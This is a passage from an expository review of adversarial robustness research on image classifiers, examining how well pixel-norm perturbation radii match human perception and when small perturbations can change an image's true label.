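If models fail mainly on images that people also find hard, letting the models abstain on those images might help. Zhang and Evans tested this on an adversarially trained model at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255. They removed the 2% of test images with a label uncertainty above 0.7. The model's accuracy rose from 89.7% to 90.3% on unaltered images, and its robust accuracy rose from 59.5% to 60.4%. Removing any other 2% of the images could have raised robust accuracy to at most 60.7%.

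These percentages imply that attacks had succeeded on about 170 of the 200 removed images, or 85%, compared with 40.5% of the whole test set, so the votes were very good at picking out images on which the model would fail. But the removed images made up only about 4% of the roughly 4,050 images on which attacks succeeded. An uncertain image can matter to the theorem even if it is not a failure, because an attacker may be able to move a clear image towards it. In this experiment, though, nearly all the failures started from images with a score of 0.7 or less.

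This method would also be hard to use in practice. The experiment relied on about 50 human votes on the original version of each image. A deployed classifier would receive only the altered image, without votes, so it would need to estimate how uncertain people would be. The network-based method that Zhang and Evans tried was poor at this. More than 75% of the images it flagged had a label uncertainty below 0.5.

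## How well do pixel distances match what people see?

Anyone who uses a perturbation radius assumes that images close together look alike to people. Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, separate this assumption into two conditions. A small distance is sufficient for similarity if every image within the radius looks like the original, and necessary if every image that looks like the original lies within the radius.

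A small distance under a pixel norm is neither sufficient nor necessary for people to give two images the same label. An attacker can therefore claim success with an image that people would relabel too, and a model can pass every test within the radius and still fail on harmless changes outside it.

### Two kinds of mismatch

Raising every value in a 224 by 224 colour image by 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1, makes the picture a little brighter but leaves it easy to recognize. This change has an ℓ2 length of 0.1 × √150,528, or about 39. Tramèr and colleagues show that shorter changes can replace the object in an ImageNet photograph. A change of length 19 turns a goldfinch into a pineapple, and one of length 22 turns a hermit crab into a strawberry. They also add random noise of length 19 to the goldfinch picture, and the noise is imperceptible.

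These lengths are comparable only if the pixel scales match, and Tramèr and colleagues do not state theirs. It cannot be 0 to 255, because on that scale changing the three colours of a single pixel by 11 levels each gives a length of 19. On a 0 to 1 scale, a length of 19 is enough to change all three colours by 0.3 in about 1,300 pixels, which would fill a square 37 pixels wide, about the size of a small object. If they used a scale from −1 to 1, as some networks do, the pineapple would need a length of only 9.5 on the 0 to 1 scale, and the mismatch would be even larger.

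Two images can also look the same to people but be far apart in pixel distance. In a picture of vertical black and white stripes, each one pixel wide, moving the pattern sideways by one pixel turns every black pixel white and every white pixel black. People still see the same stripes, but the ℓ∞ distance is 1, the largest possible, and the ℓ0 and ℓ2 distances are also at their maximum.

Photographs show a similar but smaller effect. Sharif and colleagues give the distances for two 32 by 32 photographs, of a dog and a horse, that other researchers had slightly shifted and rotated. In each, at least 3,010 of the 3,072 values changed, the ℓ2 distance was at least 15.83, and the ℓ∞ distance was at least 0.87. Both distances are about 30 times the usual CIFAR-10 radii.

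Some norms suit a given task better than others. Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, looked for the closest MNIST digits with different labels, leaving out 1s because many of them look like 7s. The closest pair in the ℓ1 norm, which adds up the sizes of all the changes, was a 7 and a 9 that were 19.9 apart in ℓ1 and 3.21 apart in ℓ2. Changing every pixel in a digit by 0.3 at random leaves the digit readable but moves it 235 in ℓ1 and 8.4 in ℓ2. Both norms therefore put the 7 closer to the 9 than to a noisy copy of itself. The ℓ∞ norm gets the order right, with a distance of 0.3 to the noisy copy and 0.996 to the 9. Goodfellow adds that ℓ0 and ℓ1 can do better in other examples.

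The early argument for ℓ∞ was based more on how cameras work than on what people see. According to *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016), the idea was that digital devices don't register changes below a certain size. The paper calls the choice of ℓ∞ reasonable but arbitrary, because how visible a change is to people also depends on how many pixels change.

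### When do people notice a change?

Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, surveyed 32 papers and found that 27 used pixel norms in their attacks. Of these, about 20% assumed without evidence that norms match human perception, half used norms because other papers did, and the rest gave no justification.

Sen and colleagues then tested the assumption. Participants looked at a 299-by-299-pixel photograph of a panda, a macaw or a cat and pressed a key to strengthen a perturbation step by step. They stopped when the picture looked just noticeably different, and could return to the original at any time. Each photograph had ten perturbation patterns, two of them from standard attacks on a network. In four other trials, the picture suddenly became very noisy at a preset step. Sen and colleagues excluded anyone who stopped more than two steps away from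 that point, which left 42 of the 68 participants.

If a norm matched human perception, all versions of a photograph with a just-noticeable change would be equally far from the original. The table shows the typical thresholds for the panda and the ℓ2 lengths calculated from the medians on a 0 to 1 scale.

| Change | Values changed | Change per value when noticed (ℓ∞) | ℓ2 length |
|---|---|---|---|
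| One-step attack on a network | Nearly all 268,203 | About 4/255 | 8.1 |
| Square in the middle, all colours | 30,603 | 6/255 | 4.1 |
| Whole picture, all colours | 268,203 | 9.5/255 | 19.3 |
| 96 scattered pixels, all colours | 288 | 31/255 | 2.1 |
| 288 scattered pixels, red only | 288 | 57.5/255 | 3.8 |

The thresholds differ by a factor of 14 in ℓ∞ and 9 in ℓ2. In the third row, every value moves towards mid-grey, and people only just notice a change of length 19.3. A change of about that length turns a bird into a fruit in Tramèr and colleagues' photograph.

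Other ℓp norms have the same problem. The last two patterns each change 288 values by equal amounts, so at equal strength every ℓp norm of the list of values is the same for both. Yet people noticed the red dots only when they were almost twice as strong. On the cat photograph, Sen and colleagues compared 288 red values scattered at random with 288 around the cat's eyes. The median threshold was 62 levels for the scattered values and 37 for the eyes. An ℓp norm cannot capture this difference because it does not depend on where the changes are.

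People also noticed the change more easily when it was applied only to the middle square than when it was applied to the whole picture, even though the whole picture includes the square. Sen and colleagues suspect that the edge of the square stood out against the black and white panda.

Of the measures compared, the ℓ3 norm varied least across the just-noticeable images, though it still varied a lot. The experiment used ten patterns, and with a different mix another norm could vary least.

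The first row of the table suggests that perturbations at the usual ImageNet radius of 4/255 are not reliably invisible. The typical participant noticed the attack pattern at about that strength when they could compare the image with the original.

### When do people change the label?

Sharif and colleagues tested whether people still gave altered images their original labels. They divided 399 people among three experiments, one for each norm, and assigned each person to one of three groups. The first group labelled unaltered images, the second labelled images altered to fool a network, and the third labelled images altered about as much, but to mislead people as well. Each person labelled 25 images, choosing from ten classes.

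For the ℓ0 experiment, a member of the team edited digits by hand. For the other two experiments, the researchers used SSIM (structural similarity), a measure of how similar two images are in brightness, contrast and local structure. They steered the second group's images towards a high SSIM with the originals and the third group's towards a low one.

| Change | Dataset | Accuracy on unaltered images | Altered to fool a network | Altered to mislead people too |
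|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ0, 4–5% of pixels | MNIST | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| ℓ2, length 6 | CIFAR-10 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| ℓ∞, 0.1 | CIFAR-10 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

In the ℓ2 experiment, both sets of altered images were at a distance of exactly 6 from their originals, but people labelled 89% of one set correctly and 57% of the other. Any single radius would include both sets or exclude both, so it can't reflect this difference.

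People's confidence ratings suggest that the digits and the photographs failed in different ways. On a scale from 1 to 5, their confidence in the hand-edited digits averaged 4.19, almost as high as for untouched digits, so they had apparently seen a different digit. Their confidence in the misleading photographs was only about 3, so many of those photographs had probably become hard to recognize without clearly turning into something else.

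The CIFAR-10 changes were also larger than usual. Their ℓ2 length of 6 is 12 times the customary radius of 0.5, and their ℓ∞ size of 0.1 is about three times the customary 8/255. Sharif and colleagues acknowledge that smaller changes might not mislead people. Their experiments show that a small norm does not guarantee similarity in general, but leave open whether it does at the customary radii.

### A distance aligned with the oracle

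Tramèr and colleagues define an ideal distance between images. Let x and x₁ be any two images with the same label, and x₂ any image without that label. A distance is aligned with the labelling oracle if it always satisfies

dist(x, x₁) < dist(x, x₂).

Every picture of a cat must be closer to every other picture of a cat than to anything else. Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing such a distance is as hard as solving the whole classification task:

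1. Suppose we have an aligned distance. Choose one example image from each class. To label a new image, find the nearest example and copy its label. By definition, the example from the correct class is nearer than all the others, so the label is always right.
2. Conversely, suppose we have a perfect classifier. Set the distance between two images to 0 if the classifier gives them the same label and to 1 otherwise. This distance is aligned.

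If a distance were aligned with human perception, ten example images would be enough to label every possible image of a digit. It would be unreasonable to expect a simple formula to match perception that well.

But alignment is a much stronger condition than a useful radius requires. In the earlier example of numbers labelled "low" or "high", with the boundary at 0.5, the number 0.45 is 0.40 away from 0.05, which has the same label, but only 0.07 away from 0.52, which has the other. Ordinary distance is therefore misaligned with the labels even in this simple task.

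Even when a gap separates two classes, points in different classes can be closer together than points in the same class. If "low" runs from 0 to 0.4 and "high" from 0.6 to 1, then 0.4 is closer to 0.6 than to 0. To prevent this, the gap would have to be wider than either class. For photographs, a distant black cat in the snow and a close-up of a ginger cat's face would have to be closer together than any cat and any dog.

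A radius around an image is safe if no image within it has a different label. Tramèr and colleagues write ε*(x) for the size of the smallest change that gives x a new label, so any radius below ε*(x) is safe whether or not the distance is aligned. But they argue that when the distance is misaligned, such a radius leaves out some images with the same label as x, and the model might get those wrong. A larger radius takes in images with a different label, which a model that is robust at that radius must get wrong.

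The first half of this dilemma is weaker than the second. In the interval example, ε* for 0.45 is 0.05, so a radius of 0.01 is safe. That radius leaves out 0.05, 0.20 and most other low numbers, so robustness within it does not depend on how a classifier labels them, but the perfect classifier still labels them all correctly.

The proof therefore rules out an easy distance that fully solves recognition. A distance that solves only part of the problem could still be very useful if its safe radius included many of the harmless changes that ℓp norms exclude, such as brightening a picture or shifting it slightly.

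### Perceptual metrics

A perceptual metric is a distance designed or trained to agree with human judgments of similarity. SSIM is an early example, and it fails in some of the same ways as pixel norms. Sharif and colleagues found two pictures of different animals with an SSIM of 0.89, where 1 means identical. One of these pictures and a noisy copy of it had an SSIM of only 0.77. The slightly shifted and rotated horse had an SSIM of just 0.36 with the original.

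Richard Zhang, Phillip Isola and colleagues introduced a learned metric called LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity) in 2018. It compares two images as follows:

1. Run both images through a network trained to classify photographs, and record its internal activity at several layers. Each position in a layer has a list of numbers describing that part of the image.
2. Rescale each list to length 1, and subtract the second image's list from the first's.
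3. Multiply each difference by a weight, square the results and add them up.
4. Average over the positions in each layer, then add the layers together.

The early layers respond to edges and colours and the later ones to larger patterns, so LPIPS can detect a change in texture even when every pixel has changed only slightly. The weights come from human judgments. People saw a small piece of an image with two distorted versions of it, and chose the version closer to the original. Zhang and colleagues fitted the weights so that the chosen version would usually have the smaller distance.

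These judgments are about which of two distortions is milder. They don't establish how large a distance can get before people notice the change or label the image differently, so anyone who uses LPIPS for robustness still has to choose a radius and check it with people.

Cassidy Laidlaw, Sahil Singla and Soheil Feizi used a version of this distance for adversarial training in 2021. They allowed any image within a given LPIPS distance of the original, which can include small shifts and colour changes as well as noise. Finding attacks in this set is harder than in an ℓ∞ ball, where a program can clip each pixel change to the limit. One of their methods instead raises the classifier's loss while penalizing images that exceed the LPIPS limit.

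They call training on the resulting images perceptual adversarial training. They tested it on CIFAR-10 and 100 ImageNet classes, using five kinds of attack that the model had not trained on, including spatial distortions and recolouring. An image counted as a success only if the model withstood all five. On this measure, models trained this way were more than twice as accurate as the next best ones. Training with a broader distance can therefore protect a model against changes that nobody specified in advance, which training within an ℓp radius often fails to do.

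LPIPS depends on a neural network, so an attacker can search for images that are close according to the metric but look quite different to people, or the reverse. Kettunen, Härkönen and Lehtinen showed in 2019 that attacks can make LPIPS strongly contradict human judgments. They reported that averaging the metric over many random transformations of the images made it much harder to attack.

In a related example, Sen and colleagues measured the distance between images by how much the activity in a network's last hidden layer changed. For the macaw, the just-noticeable version with scattered red dots was 1.8 from the original, while the just-noticeable version made by an attack was 13.6 away. People found the two changes equally hard to see, but a radius of 5 would exclude the attack, even though a robustness test should include changes that faint. The example is extreme because the researchers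 measured distance with the same network they had attacked.

A reliable learned metric therefore needs a network that matches human judgments even on images designed to fool it. Building such a network is much of the problem the metric was supposed to help solve.

Automated metrics were still an unreliable substitute for human judgment in 2025. In *SCOOTER*, Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025) criticize papers that rely only on these metrics, citing evidence that standard perceptual metrics predict human perception poorly. They also tried GPT-4o, a general-purpose AI model that can read images, as a first check for visible changes. It consistently flagged altered images from four of six attacks, although people could detect the changes from all six.

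### Asking people whether an image looks altered

*SCOOTER* is a procedure for measuring whether people notice alterations made without an ℓp limit, such as recolouring a wall. Fazlija and colleagues require a successful attack to meet three conditions:

- People's most common label for the altered image is the same as for the original.
- The model gives a different label.
- The average human rating of how modified the image looks differs from the rating of real images by at most a small tolerance, which they set at 0.2 points.

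For the third condition, Fazlija and colleagues require evidence that any difference between altered and real images is smaller than the tolerance. This corrects the common error of treating a failure to find a clear difference as evidence that there is none, since a small study might find no clear difference simply because it has too few participants.

Their online study takes about 18 minutes. Participants first pass a colour-blindness test with five images, because many of these attacks alter colours, and then a check that they understand the task. Further checks during the study identify inattentive participants. The researchers collected more than 34,000 ratings from 346 participants. They tested three attacks that change colours and three that use diffusion models, a type of image generator. None of the six produced images that met the standard for imperceptibility.

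Dutta and Zhang (2025), in *IAP*, compared two kinds of altered patch, each covering 14% of a picture. Twenty-eight people saw pairs of an original and an altered copy, and could pick either picture as the altered one or answer that both looked clean or both looked altered. They identified the altered picture 94.5% of the time when every change in the patch stayed within an ℓ∞ radius of 16/255, but only 4.2% of the time when the patch had no such limit and favoured changes that people are bad at noticing.

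All 28 participants had a background in machine learning and most knew about adversarial examples, so they were probably more alert than the average viewer. However, the option "both look clean" let participants with a faint suspicion avoid guessing. A test that forced them to choose one of the two pictures might have shown that they were more sensitive to the patches they seemed to miss.

Whether a change counts as "imperceptible" also depends on whether viewers can compare the altered image with the original. Sen and colleagues' participants could switch back to the original, and Dutta and Zhang's saw it next to the altered copy. Fazlija and colleagues' definition applies to an image viewed on its own, as a person would normally encounter it. A uniform change in brightness could be obvious in both experiments but impossible to detect when the altered image is viewed alone.

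### Are pixel radii still a useful test?

Researchers knew early on that norms were imperfect. *The Human Visual System and Adversarial AI* (2020) quotes Carlini and Wagner, who called them "reasonable approximations of human perceptual distance" in 2017 and left the search for better metrics to future work. Goodfellow justifies using them as convenient to implement and to study mathematically. Certified models rely on this convenience, because a proof that covers every image in a ball requires a precise description of the ball.

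The best defence of small ℓp radii is that they provide a necessary test of robustness. A model that labels a panda as a gibbon after a change nobody would care about has made a mistake, however well it handles rotations or new colours. The test serves this purpose even though the ℓp ball leaves out many harmless changes.

In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018), Gilmer, Adams and colleagues argued that most papers on defences studied abstract games unrelated to any specific security problem. A real attacker rarely has to start from a particular image and stay within a small distance of it. Someone trying to get a forbidden picture past a filter can crop it, add a border or choose another picture.

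Modern Descartes' *An Adversarial Adversarial Paper Review Review* compares the focus on norms to searching for a lost key only under a streetlight. It adds that most defences reduce accuracy on ordinary images, which helps an attacker who tries unaltered pictures until the model gets one wrong.

These are strong objections to the claim that a model is secure because it is robust within an ℓp radius, but they don't refute the more modest claim that failure within a small radius reveals a real defect. Whether that claim holds depends on the radius. At 4/255 on ImageNet, where people's labels are stable under the known attacks, a model that changes its answer is almost certainly wrong. But at 0.1 on CIFAR-10, Sharif and colleagues' participants gave the original label to only 36% of the most misleading images, so a model that changes its answer on the rest may match people's labels.

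## Can a perturbation within the allowed radius change the true label?

The first studies of images whose class changes while a network's answer stays the same did not limit the size of the change. In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) found that they could replace nearly everything people use to recognize a picture without affecting the network's output. Later work added a radius and found that people's labels for handwritten digits can change even within a radius at which a model had been proven robust.

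### Keeping the output and changing the picture

A network that classifies MNIST digits takes in 784 numbers and outputs ten scores, called logits, one for each class. Many different images must therefore share the same logits. To find such images, Jacobsen and colleagues built an invertible network. It outputs as many numbers as it receives, and running it backwards recovers the image exactly. Ten of the outputs serve as logits, and the classifier ignores the rest.

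The attack combines two images, such as a 3 and a 7:

1. Run both images through the network.
2. Keep the logits of the 3, but take all the other outputs from the 7.
3. Run the network backwards on this combination to produce a new image.

The new image has exactly the same logits as the 3, so the network assigns both images the same class probabilities. But the new image looks like a 7, because what people see depends almost entirely on the outputs that the classifier ignores. The attack also worked on ImageNet, where all 1,000 class probabilities stayed the same.

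The invertible network mislabelled 29.5% of ImageNet validation images, about the same as the 30.4% for ResNet-18, a standard network. Jacobsen and colleagues found the same weakness in ResNet-152, a larger standard network that cannot run backwards, by searching for images whose logits nearly matched those of a different picture.

Tramèr and colleagues added a radius because matching only the final label is trivial when the change can be any size, although matching the logits is demanding even then. The radius also makes the result relevant to claims of robustness. A claim that a model withstands changes of up to 0.3 doesn't cover replacing a 3 with a 7. But if a change of 0.3 can turn a 3 into an 8, the model should not keep its answer throughout that radius.

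### How much contrast a radius can remove

Within an ℓ∞ radius of ε, an attacker can darken a bright pixel by ε and brighten a dark one by ε, which reduces the difference between them by 2ε. In MNIST, most pixels are close to either 0 (black background) or 1 (white stroke). At a radius of 0.5, the attacker can set every pixel to 0.5 and turn any digit into the same uniform grey square.

A classifier can give that square only one label, so its robust accuracy at a radius of 0.5 can't exceed the share of digits in the most common class, about one in ten. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) recommends checking that accuracy falls to random guessing when the distortion is high. If it doesn't, the attack is probably too weak.

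At a radius of 0.4, the attacker can't erase the whole digit but can change parts of it. To turn a 3 into an 8, the attacker can draw the missing strokes at a brightness of 0.4, which is easy to see on a black background. To hide a stroke, the attacker can dim it to 0.6 and brighten its surroundings to 0.4, leaving a contrast of only 0.2. The untouched strokes still have a contrast of 1, so they stand out more.

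A computer can nevertheless recover the original digit. Pixels that started at 0 are now at most 0.4, and pixels that started at 1 are now at least 0.6, so rounding each pixel to 0 or 1 restores them all. According to *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017), more than 80% of the pixels in an average MNIST image are exactly 0 or 1, and only 6% lie between 0.2 and 0.8. Changes of up to 0.3 can therefore alter the rounded values of at most 6% of the pixels.

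A classifier that rounds its input is highly robust in the ℓ∞ norm, but rounding removes strokes that people can see. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) shows an image of a 1 and an altered version that people read as a 4. The two images are identical after rounding.

### Building the altered digits

Tramèr and colleagues wrote a program to find small changes that would make people read a digit differently. The program doesn't use the model under test, so the same images can serve for every model. For ℓ0 changes, which count altered pixels, it works as follows:

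1. Take a test digit, such as an 8, and collect the training images with any other label. Leave out the 20% that are least typical of their class.
2. Make many versions of each training image by rotating it up to 20 degrees, shifting it up to 6 pixels, slanting it up to 20% and resizing it up to 50%. These changes should not alter how people read the digit.
3. Choose the version that differs from the 8 in the fewest pixels. In the paper's example, this is a 3.
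4. Mark the pixels where the 8 and the 3 differ by more than half the brightness range, and group them into regions.
5. Apply every possible combination of these regions to the 8. Three regions give eight candidates, including the unaltered 8.
6. Use an image generator to score how plausible each candidate is as a digit of the new class, and keep a good candidate with few changes.

The last three steps remove differences that do not affect the label, such as a slightly longer tail. On average, they halved the number of changed pixels. The successful images differed from their originals in 25.9 pixels on average, or about 3% of the image.

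For ℓ∞ changes, the program picks a target class that the digit can easily turn into. A 1, for instance, always becomes a 7 or a 4. The program aligns a training image of that class with the digit as before, then moves every pixel towards the training image by at most 0.3 or 0.4.

One of the researchers also altered 50 randomly chosen test digits by hand, trying to make each one look like a different digit. An image editor enforced the limit on each change. Unlike the program, a person can see which strokes matter and concentrate the permitted changes on those.

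### What people saw

Forty people each labelled 100 digits, half of them unaltered and half chosen at random from the altered sets. The researchers counted an attack as successful if at least 70% of the people who saw the image agreed on a label different from the original. Everyone agreed on the label for 98 of the 100 unaltered digits, and more than 90% agreed on each of the other two.

| Images | Share with a new label |
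|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0% |
| ℓ0, program | 55% |
| ℓ∞ 0.3, program | 21% |
| ℓ∞ 0.3, by hand | 26% |
| ℓ∞ 0.4, program | 37% |
| ℓ∞ 0.4, by hand | 88% |

The 55% and 21% figures probably don't follow the 70% rule. For the 100 ℓ0 images, Tramèr and colleagues report 55 with a new label, 34 with the original label and 18 without agreement, a total of 107. The 2019 paper by Jacobsen and colleagues, an earlier version of the same study, reports 48, 34 and 18, a total of 100. It also states that people agreed on a new label for 14 of the images at 0.3, although its table gives 21%.

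The larger figures probably count every image whose most popular label changed, even if fewer than 70% of people chose the new label. Both papers use this looser rule to select images for testing models. Under the 70% rule, the program would have succeeded on 48% of the ℓ0 images and 14% of those at 0.3. The 37% figure may also use the looser rule, but Tramèr and colleagues state that the 88% figure uses the 70% rule.

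Each altered image also got few labels. The 40 people gave about 2,000 labels to altered digits. If the researchers spread these evenly over the 300 images made by the program and at least 50 made by hand, each image got fewer than six, so one person's answer could often decide whether an attack counted.

These problems matter less for the hand-edited digits at 0.4, because 44 of the 50 (88%) changed label. The editor may have missed a possible change in the other six, so 88% is a lower-bound estimate of the share of digits whose label can change within that radius. The corrupted-instance definition always expects the original label, so people would have a robust accuracy of at most about 12% under it.

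### Do models follow the new labels?

Tramèr and colleagues next tested whether models gave the altered digits the new labels people had given them. They included only the attacks that had changed people's most popular answer, which left 55 ℓ0 images, 21 ℓ∞ images at radius 0.3, and 37 ℓ∞ images at radius 0.4. The table compares the results with ordinary robust accuracy, which requires models to give the original label. The ABS and Binary-ABS models come from *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST* (Schott, Rauber and colleagues, 2018).

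| Model | Robust accuracy, ℓ∞ 0.3 | Matches new labels, ℓ0 | Matches new labels, ℓ∞ 0.3 | Matches new labels, ℓ∞ 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 0% | 80% | 33% | 51% |
| ABS | 8% | 58% | 14% | 18% |
| Binary-ABS | 77% | 47% | 0% | 8% |
| Adversarially trained, ℓ∞ 0.3 | 92% | 56% | 0% | 16% |
| Adversarially trained, ℓ2 2 | 1% | 27% | 5% | 19% |

The two models with the highest robust accuracy at 0.3 matched none of the new labels at that radius. Schott and colleagues had reported that successful attacks on their model mostly moved digits strongly towards the perceptual boundary between two classes, which suggests that its mistakes were similar to people's. But Binary-ABS, which has a robust accuracy of 60% at 0.4, matched only 8% of the new labels at that radius.

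These percentages leave out the altered digits that people still labelled as before, where a model that keeps its answer is right, so they are not overall accuracies. The samples are also small. For example, the undefended network's 33% at 0.3 is 7 images out of 21. Some comparisons also go beyond what a model's designers promised, since a model trained to withstand changes of 0.3 need not withstand 0.4.

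The comparison also depends on the undefended network. In the 2019 version, that network matched 54% of the new ℓ0 labels, slightly fewer than ABS or the model adversarially trained at ℓ∞ 0.3, and it matched none of the new labels at ℓ∞ 0.3. The claim that every robust model does worse than an undefended one is therefore less certain than the later table suggests.

In a follow-up, Rauter and colleagues compared two networks with the same design on hand-edited digits from Tramèr and colleagues' study. The ordinary network agreed with human labels on 80.0% of the digits and the adversarially trained one on 57.9%, which supports the general pattern. The comparison does not explain why adversarial training lowers agreement.

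Rauter and colleagues also found that the attack program often assigned its images the wrong labels. When they trained an ordinary network on 500 of these images with the program's labels, its accuracy on unaltered digits fell from 99.9% to 7.9%. With labels from ten people, it fell only to 95.0%. Human labels clearly worked better, although 7.9% is worse than guessing, so the training procedure may have had other problems too.

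### A valid proof of the wrong claim

The certified model had a proof covering every change of up to 0.4. *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (2019) describes a way to construct such proofs, called interval bound propagation:

1. Replace each pixel value with the range of values that the attacker could give it.
2. Calculate the range of every number in the network's next layer. If a unit computes 2a − b, where a lies between 0.1 and 0.3 and b between 0.4 and 0.6, its result lies between −0.4 and 0.2.
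3. Repeat this for each layer, and find the smallest possible lead of the test label's score over every other score.
4. If all these leads are positive, no image in the ball can get another label.

The model is certified on 87% of test digits. Tramèr and colleagues ran it on all 100 of the program's images at a radius of 0.4, including those that had not changed people's answers. It gave 96% of them their original label but matched the human labels on only 63% (the paper's introduction says 60%). It matched the human labels on 12% of the 50 hand-edited digits.

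The paper describes 12% as no better than chance, but it is more informative to compare it with a model that repeats each digit's original label without looking at the altered image. Such a model would score 63% on the program's images and 12% on the hand-edited ones, because people kept the original label for those shares of the images. The certified model repeated the original labels almost exactly as such a model would, and its proof requires it to do so for most digits.

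The proof shows that f(x′) = O(x) for every image x′ in the ball around a certified digit x, so the model gives all of these images the original digit's human label. Calling this "87% accuracy under attack" assumes that f(x′) = O(x′), which follows only if no change within the radius alters the human label. The calculation inside the network is correct, but some changes within the radius do alter the human label.

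The proof even implies that the model makes some mistakes. If people's labels can change within the radius for 88% of digits, and the model provably keeps its answer for 87%, then both are true for at least 75%. For each of these digits, the ball contains an image that the model must get wrong. The 75% is approximate because the 88% comes from only 50 digits. A certificate that covered more digits at the same radius would guarantee more mistakes.

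*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* notes that certificates are also limited because they usually cover particular test images and do not guarantee robustness for new ones. Testing on a larger sample of digits can reduce this uncertainty, but the radius will still be too large if people's labels change within it.

*Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) avoids the false assumption by counting a change as adversarial only if the true label stays the same, as Suggala and colleagues' definition does. If a 3 becomes an 8 and the model still labels it a 3, this counts as an error in classifying the new image, provided that image belongs to the set the model is supposed to classify.

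### CIFAR-10 photographs

A radius of 0.4 is about 13 times the usual ℓ∞ radius for CIFAR-10 and 25 times the usual radius for ImageNet. MNIST images are also simple, nearly black and white strokes. The results on digits are therefore weak evidence of how often perturbations of the usual size change the labels of photographs.

The contrast calculation still applies. A radius of 16/255 can reduce the difference between two pixel values by 0.13, and 32/255 can reduce it by 0.25. These reductions could blur the outline of a brown frog on brown leaves, but are not enough to hide a black cat on snow.

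In *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds*, Addepalli, Jain and colleagues (2022) show examples of perturbed CIFAR-10 images. At a radius of 8/255, the images look unchanged. At 16/255, some look partly like another class, including a frog that begins to resemble a deer. At 32/255, many seem to have changed class completely, and Addepalli and colleagues conclude that robustness at that radius is not practically relevant.

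They suggest that an image's contrast determines how large a perturbation must be to change its class. In their examples, low-contrast images take on another class at radii where high-contrast images keep their original one. The effect also depends on the network used to compute the perturbation. Perturbations computed from an adversarially trained network can make an image resemble the target class, whereas perturbations of the same size computed from an ordinary network often leave it recognizable.

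This visual evidence comes from selected examples, so it does not show what share of CIFAR-10 labels changes at each radius. Tramèr and colleagues also cite an experiment by Sharif and colleagues at a radius of about 25/255, but many of the misleading photographs in that experiment had probably become hard to recognize without clearly gaining a new label.

Changed labels would also make robust accuracy at large radii hard to interpret. For one adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model in Addepalli and colleagues' comparison, robust accuracy at 16/255 was 23.1% under a strong set of standard attacks and 30.9% under two gradient-free attacks. The researchers prefer the gradient-free attacks at this radius because they tend to preserve the human label. The difference of about 8 points could come from label changes under the standard attacks, from the gradient-free attacks being weaker, or from both.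 People would have to label the perturbed images to separate these causes.

Even so, Tramèr and colleagues report that some researchers have trained CIFAR-10 models to withstand changes as large as 32/255. *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* reports the first certified results on CIFAR-10 at 16/255. Like the certificate for digits, these certificates could cover images whose true label has changed, but how many do depends on how often people would relabel the photographs.

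### ImageNet photographs

For ImageNet, Tramèr and colleagues rely mainly on individual examples. Besides the goldfinch that becomes a pineapple, the 2019 version of their study, by Jacobsen and colleagues, shows a photograph in which a strawberry replaces a tennis ball. The change has an ℓ2 length of 23.2, slightly less than a barely visible noise pattern added to the same photograph. Jacobsen and colleagues acknowledge that the example is ambiguous because the photograph contains two objects.

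Tramèr and colleagues argue that the problem must arise in any dataset with small objects, since a small ℓ2 change can cover one. The radius determines how small the object must be. At an ℓ2 radius of 3, an attacker who changes each colour channel by 0.3 can alter only about 33 pixels, fewer than in a 6-by-6 square, and few ImageNet labels depend on an object that small.

They also cite a patterned change of 16/255 in ℓ∞ that makes a cat look like a print on a shower curtain, and "shower curtain" is another ImageNet class. A person might still call the picture a cat with a strange texture. In the experiments by Veerabadran and colleagues, which used different attacks, people made relatively few naming errors at this radius.

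Gaziv and colleagues' experiment is stronger evidence that perturbations can change the labels of natural photographs, because people often named the animal the researchers had chosen. But its ℓ2 radius of 30 was ten times the radius used to train the attacked network, so it does not show that labels change within the usual radii.

### Choosing a safer radius

Tramèr and colleagues acknowledge that MNIST can be a poor choice for studying adversarial examples. They used it because it was the only image dataset on which models had become robust at substantial radii. They expect the same problem on other datasets once models become robust enough. This is plausible, but whether it happens depends on the radii developers choose.

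*Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (2019) describes one safeguard, used in a benchmark with 100 ImageNet classes. For each type of attack, the maximum distortion is the smallest at which either an adversarially trained model's accuracy falls below 25% or the images begin to confuse people. Human judgment therefore helps set the allowed distortion before anyone calculates a robust error.

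A single maximum radius for a whole dataset may not suit every image. Jacobsen and colleagues found that some pairs of digits were easier to turn into each other than other pairs, and Addepalli and colleagues' examples suggest that low-contrast photographs change class under smaller perturbations.

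## Why does robustness training make models ignore changes that people see?

Adversarial training penalizes a model for changing its answer anywhere within the perturbation radius. If the radius is large enough to include images that people would label differently from the original, a model can do well in training only by ignoring changes that people see. But models also seem to become less responsive to visible changes when the radius is small, and that needs a different explanation.

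### The trade-off

The trade-off that Tramèr and colleagues describe depends on ε*(x), the size of the smallest change that gives an image x a new true label. If a model labels x correctly and keeps that label for all changes up to at least size ε*(x), it must mislabel some image whose true label has changed, which is called an invariance adversarial example. If it keeps the label only for smaller changes, it may still fail on larger harmless ones, such as thickening or slightly shifting a digit.

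The calculation for the certified model works for any model. If q is the share of images with ε*(x) ≤ ε, and ρ is the robust error at radius ε, then at least q − ρ of all images have an invariance adversarial example. If q is 30%, reducing the robust error from 25% to 5% raises this guaranteed minimum from 5% to 25%.

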